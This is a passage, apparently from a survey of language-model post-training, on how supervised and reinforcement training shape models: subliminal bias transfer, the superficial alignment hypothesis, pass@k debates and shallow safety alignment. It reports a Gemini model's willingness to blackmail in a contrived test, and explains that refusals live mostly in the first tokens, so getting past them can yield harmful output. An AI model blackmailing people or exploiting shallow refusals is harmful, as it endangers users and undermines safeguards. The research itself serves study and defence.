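Demonstrations can teach a model things that nobody chose to teach, as WildChat's refusals show, and this is harder to prevent when the effect is less visible. Liu, Xu and colleagues used politically or religiously slanted models to answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests of mathematics, knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the slant in every combination tested, even when they came from a different model family, although the training data contained no explicit questions of opinion.

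Removing the obvious examples may not help. In a second post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied three unwanted traits in Gemini: expressing negative emotion when a user keeps saying it is wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and being willing to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data. The doubts about the date and the blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when other companies' models answered the same prompts. The answers, rather than the prompts or the base model, were therefore the main source of these two traits. Negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the answers, and fell when the team used Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's.

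To find the answers responsible, the team picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, for the doubts about the date, and the 540 where an answer involved role-play, for blackmail. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with answers from the Olmo data removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team could not tell whether milder signs of the behaviour in the remaining data were enough to teach it, or whether the model picked up a general character from Gemini's other answers that included the trait. A developer who finds an unwanted habit may therefore do better to replace the affected answers with good ones from another source than to filter them out.

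Later training can remove such habits, but it can also remove values that were instilled deliberately. The second SFT stage that restored political balance in Llama would just as easily have removed a leaning that its developer wanted. Further fine-tuning on the other party's answers flipped at least 20% of answers even in the most stable group of models, and over 80% in some that had been through three stages. A company that fine-tunes a released model on its own demonstrations adds another such stage, so a safety test done beforehand is no longer good evidence about the model it will use.

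## Does alignment training add abilities or only a style?

Alignment training changes how a model answers and usually raises its test scores. Researchers disagree about whether it also gives the model abilities that pretraining did not. If SFT only selects a format, a few demonstrations are enough, and any missing ability has to come from pretraining or a later stage. If SFT teaches skills, its content limits what preference training and reinforcement learning can build on.

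### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the best-known version of the format view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already continue text in the style of many kinds of author, and on this view alignment makes it settle on the style of a helpful assistant.

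If the hypothesis is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough to align a base model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without preference training. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers had a similar style.

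People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to do better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. DaVinci003 also had a different base model, so its defeat is weak evidence about the value of RLHF. The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled because both models had the same base, but it shows that good demonstrations can train a better model than a larger number of mediocre ones, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis. Only 13 of LIMA's thousand examples were about harmful requests, and the model gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 malicious prompts.

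### How many tokens does alignment change?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an aligned model answer a question. For each token in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, then recorded where that token ranked among the base model's predictions.

The chat version of Llama 2 7B chose the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and one of its top three at 92.2%. Many of the other tokens were words that set a tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or that begin a refusal. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

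The team then tried to get the same effect without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three sample answers before the user's question, using about 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's models graded the results from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official SFT version. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The smaller Llama 2 7B scored lower than its RLHF version, and Lin and colleagues say that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

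Counting the tokens on which the base and aligned models differ can understate what alignment does. The base model is given the aligned model's earlier words, which help it predict the next one. One different token can also decide whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about pastries in which the correct total is \$694. A version of the base model that had learned only the aligned model's style wrote nearly the same solution but gave \$894.

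### Three meanings of a new ability

People on different sides of this debate often mean different things by "a new ability". A model may solve a kind of problem more often than before. It may solve problems that it would probably have failed to solve before, even in hundreds of attempts. Or it may know something that was missing from its earlier training, such as the result of a recent election.

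LIMA and URIAL evaluate the quality of ordinary answers, so they mostly measure the success rate. They show that a base model can give good answers with little or no further training, but they don't test whether more training could make it solve problems it never solved before.

### Style improves sooner than reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples. They tested mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several facts. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

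$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, for example from 25% to 40%. The curve has to flatten eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but over the range tested, accuracy did not level off after a few hundred examples.

GPT-4o labeled the mistakes in every wrong answer to separate style from reasoning. Formatting mistakes nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as more examples were added. This fits the later finding that giving SFT less than a tenth of the training budget is enough to solve the cold-start problem.

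The same study shows why judgements of overall quality can mislead. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics-trained model's in 0.24%. A judge like this would also favour URIAL's well-structured answers, whether or not they were correct.

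The 1,000 demonstrations may have improved accuracy mostly by making an existing skill more reliable, so the improvement doesn't prove that SFT taught the model to reason. Wang and colleagues measured the closely related Llama 3.1 8B at 55.1% on the same benchmark with eight worked examples in the prompt and no additional training. The improvement is evidence against the claim that SFT stops helping after a few examples, but it is weaker evidence that SFT lets a model solve problems it otherwise never could.

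### What can the output layer learn by itself?

Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial by limiting which part of the network could change. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of numbers, $f(x_t)$. An output layer with weights $W$ then turns those numbers into a score for each possible next token. The team kept the base model's inner layers, $f_b$, fixed and trained only an adjustment $\Delta W$ to its output layer:

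$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W)\,f_b(x_t)$$

They chose the adjustment that brought the base model's next-token probabilities closest to the aligned model's. They counted whatever the adjusted model learned this way as superficial, because the base model still processed the text exactly as before and only its choice of words could change.

The table compares the base, adjusted and aligned versions of two Llama 2 models. The harm column gives the score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where zero is best.

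| Model | Version | GSM8K mathematics | TruthfulQA (factual answers) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.66 |
| 7B | Output layer only | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 |
| 7B | Aligned | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 |
| 13B | Base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.80 |
| 13B | Output layer only | 22.6% | 55% | 0.00 |
| 13B | Aligned | 32.4% | 71% | 0.00 |

The output layer was enough to match the aligned model on harmful requests and on a test of toxic language. On average, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial changes make up a large part of alignment, but reasoning and the use of context also depend on changes deeper in the network.

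In the same tests, training the 7B model on LIMA's data raised the harm score from 0.66 to 0.84, probably because the model became better at following all kinds of instructions. A thousand examples can therefore teach a model the format of an assistant without teaching it when to refuse.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Each of these studies uses "superficial" differently, to mean that training needs few examples, changes few tokens or changes few layers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common measure from algorithmic information theory, which quantifies information by the length of computer programs.

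They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that can use the model to reach that performance:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

$P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the weights, and length is measured in bits. The hypothesis is then that many practical tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

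All three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be written as programs containing a prompt, demonstrations with instructions to train on them, or weight changes. To keep programs short, Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed the text using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Demonstrations that the model already predicts well therefore add little to a program's length.

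No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the measured lengths are upper limits, and some are very small. On GSM8K, the unmodified base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

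The definition also answers two earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that more examples can improve a model beyond what a few achieve. The definition allows for this because it includes the target $\delta$, so a task can need little information to do well and much more to do as well as possible. The 32B model reached 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs hardly improved on that. Training only the output layer produced neither short programs nor high accuracy on Olmo 3, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to define superficial changes as those confined to that layer.

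They also found that the pretrained 7B Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved its score. Post-training made strong performance much easier to obtain and also raised the highest score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the smaller model SmolLM3. However, the post-training data of both models included the benchmark's training problems, which may explain part of both effects.

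This makes the hypothesis precise enough to measure but doesn't fully settle it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, so whether an adaptation counts as superficial remains a matter of degree. Program length also doesn't account for running time. A short program could generate practice problems, check the answers and run reinforcement learning for weeks. Under the definition, the result would count as a small addition of information, even if the model could now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

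### Does reinforcement learning only make good answers more common?

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (RLVR). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If RLVR only makes existing solutions more common, the original model should catch up given enough attempts.

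The trained models were better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

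A model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

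Yue and colleagues then measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical solutions, which suggests that training had favoured reasoning paths the base model was already likely to produce. This check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude from the broader pass@k results that current RLVR works within limits set by the base model.

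A Qwen model given supervised training on answers from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$. In this comparison, SFT extended what the model could solve and reinforcement learning did not, which is almost the reverse of the roles LIMA suggests. The important difference is that these demonstrations, unlike LIMA's, contained the reasoning of a much stronger model.

### Why pass@256 can fall while a model learns

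Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, called pass@256, is $1-(1-p)^{256}$, which is 92% for $p$ = 1%, 23% for $p$ = 0.1% and 0.03% for $p$ = one in a million. A model that fails all 256 attempts may still have a few-in-a-thousand chance of success on each one, so pass@256 can show that a problem is practically out of reach but not that the model has no chance of solving it.

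*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lower pass@256 doesn't prove the model learned nothing new. Most RLVR runs sample about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can raise the success rate but can't add to the problems the model solves in 256 attempts. It also makes the model's answers less varied, which can leave it unable to solve other problems.

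In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems and tested on two separate sets of problems. Some test problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

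Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such groups. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group, so training could still make those answers less likely and leave more probability for others. Their full method, BBG, gives the most weight to problems that the model rarely solves.

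| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, basic RLVR | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG avoided most of the narrowing, but there is only weak evidence that it helped the model solve problems the base model could not. On three benchmarks, its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three of the benchmark's 30 problems.

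### Longer training and tasks with tools

ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and periodically reset the reference policy, reported that such training extends what a model can solve, especially where the starting model is weak. To reconcile this with the results of Yue and colleagues, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two phases. At first, it favours answers that already succeed often, which can narrow the model. With prolonged training, it shifts towards less common answers and can extend what the model can solve. The number of steps can't fully explain the difference, since the Qwen model in the overtraining study became narrower as it repeated the same problems.

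Some newer results show a clear gain even with many attempts. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write formal specifications of what a program should do. It solved 85.7% of 300 test problems within 256 attempts after SFT, and 96.3% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained model solved all but one of the problems the supervised model solved, plus 33 others. It also solved more problems with eight attempts than the supervised model did with 256. These gains are hard to explain as a higher success rate on problems the supervised model could already solve easily.

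*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, across three reinforcement learning algorithms and several kinds of model. Agents act in many steps and see the results, so a better strategy can lead them to information that a single written answer could never contain.

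Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with questions that require two linked searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first identify the director. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the reinforcement-trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. SFT on expert searches for the same training questions lowered the total to 73. On mathematics, which neither model had trained on in this experiment, the reinforcement-trained model gained three problems and lost three relative to the base model.

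A gain of five and a loss of one could easily be chance. The difference between the two trained models is more convincing, since the reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and missed only one that the SFT model solved. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved how the agent used the information it retrieved, by favouring strategies the base model already had.

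### How combining skills can extend a model's reach

Training can enable a model to solve a new kind of problem just by making it more reliable at steps it already knows. Suppose a task needs 20 steps. If the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time, so a few dozen attempts will probably include a success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument for regarding such combinations of steps as new abilities.

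Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the arithmetic game Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and trees of unfamiliar shapes, though some shapes remained difficult. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved greatly at separate mathematical skills but usually failed at problems that combined two of them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the choice of training problems matters. Training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

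*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied pretraining and reinforcement learning in a controlled setting. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Standard mathematics tests often don't meet the first condition because pretraining text contains so much mathematics, which may be why Yue and colleagues found no gain on those tests.

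*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a striking case of a model learning to solve tasks that had been out of its reach. On some programming tasks, none of the starting model's sampled answers passed all the tests, so rewarding only complete success would have given it nothing to learn from. Training therefore began with partial credit for each test passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. It then suddenly found a strategy that worked, and pass@k rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

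### When the supervised data limits what follows

An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) bears directly on the order of training. The researchers taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in a number system with unfamiliar symbols. In some problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a starting number and find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the result, which suits the second.

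During SFT, one group of models trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward solutions, and a third on both, with the method chosen at random for each problem. All three groups solved about 80% of short problems after SFT. They then trained with GRPO on longer problems. The forward models levelled off at about 60% and the backward models at about 50%, while the models trained on both methods reached at least 95%. These models had learned which method to use for each kind of problem.

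Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear during reinforcement learning, but existing ones became more reliable on longer problems. Three models with nearly the same score after SFT therefore differed greatly in how much they could improve, for much the same reason that pass@k predicts later gains better than accuracy does. The missing method might have appeared in a longer or less constrained run, and the experiment covers only one small model and an artificial task. Within those limits, it shows that SFT can teach more than a format, and that leaving a method out of SFT can limit what reinforcement learning achieves.

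A few well-chosen demonstrations can sometimes add an ability the model lacks. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems at the limit of a model's ability. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, ten that the original model solved only after many attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it. The team ran SFT on the solutions, then GRPO on suitably difficult problems, and repeated the cycle three times.

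Across five models, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The method changed both the demonstrations and the choice of problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, SFT on very few examples can be part of a procedure that expands the range of problems a model can solve, so a small supervised stage isn't necessarily superficial.

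### New knowledge

Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching facts. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, so a model that has never read who won an election can learn this from rewards only by guessing, whereas a demonstration can state the winner.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. One was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question about this event was who the artist was, and a harder one was the name of the artist's father. Before the models received any news, the base model answered 8 of the direct questions correctly, and a version fine-tuned to answer questions in several steps answered 32. The fine-tuning data contained no later news, so the fine-tuned model was either making better use of what it already knew or guessing better.

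The team then supplied the news, either through further SFT or in the prompt. The model already trained on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model. SFT can therefore add knowledge and teach a model to use it, contrary to the strongest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

SFT can also make knowledge harder to retrieve. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, the Mistral base model with URIAL gave a correct answer that mentioned Meta, while the official fine-tuned version answered that the name had not changed. This is a single example, but it shows that a wrong answer from an aligned model doesn't prove that the base model lacked the fact.

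### How deep does safety training go?

The superficial view has the most support in the area of safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that common methods of safety training mainly change the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with a refusal usually continues to refuse, but if something gets it past the first few tokens of a harmful answer, it may continue much as the base model would. Chen, Perin and colleagues similarly found that the first ten or so tokens differed most between the base and aligned models, and that the output layer could learn nearly all of that difference.

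*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why alignment training mainly changes the start of a reply. People tend to put a refusal first, so the training data does too. Each token influences the ones after it, so changing the start is an efficient way to change the whole answer. The KL penalty also discourages changes that aren't needed to earn the reward.

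The KL penalty for a whole answer is the sum of the penalties at each token. Suppose the reference policy begins a refusal 1% of the time, and training raises this to 100%. The change adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence. After that opening, the reference policy would probably finish the refusal in much the same way, so the remaining tokens add very little. Once the model reliably refuses, reinforcement learning also samples few harmful answers, so the model gets little training in stopping partway through one. Behaviour cloning on flawless demonstrations similarly gives a model little training in recovering from mistakes.

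A model can still detect harm even if training has changed its behaviour only shallowly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activations partway through harmful answers. At the special tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn, the activations distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on. The model had the information it needed to stop, but ordinary training had not taught it to use that information partway through an answer.

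Different training can extend the change further into an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes augmenting the training data to extend safety behaviour beyond the opening, and limiting how much later fine-tuning can change the first tokens. The limit matters for training order because a later supervised stage on unrelated tasks can change how a model begins its answers. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment of the conversation and reaches a decision before it replies. Training changed its token probabilities throughout the assessment, with the largest change near the decision. The safety of the reply still depended heavily on that decision, which is a small part of the text.
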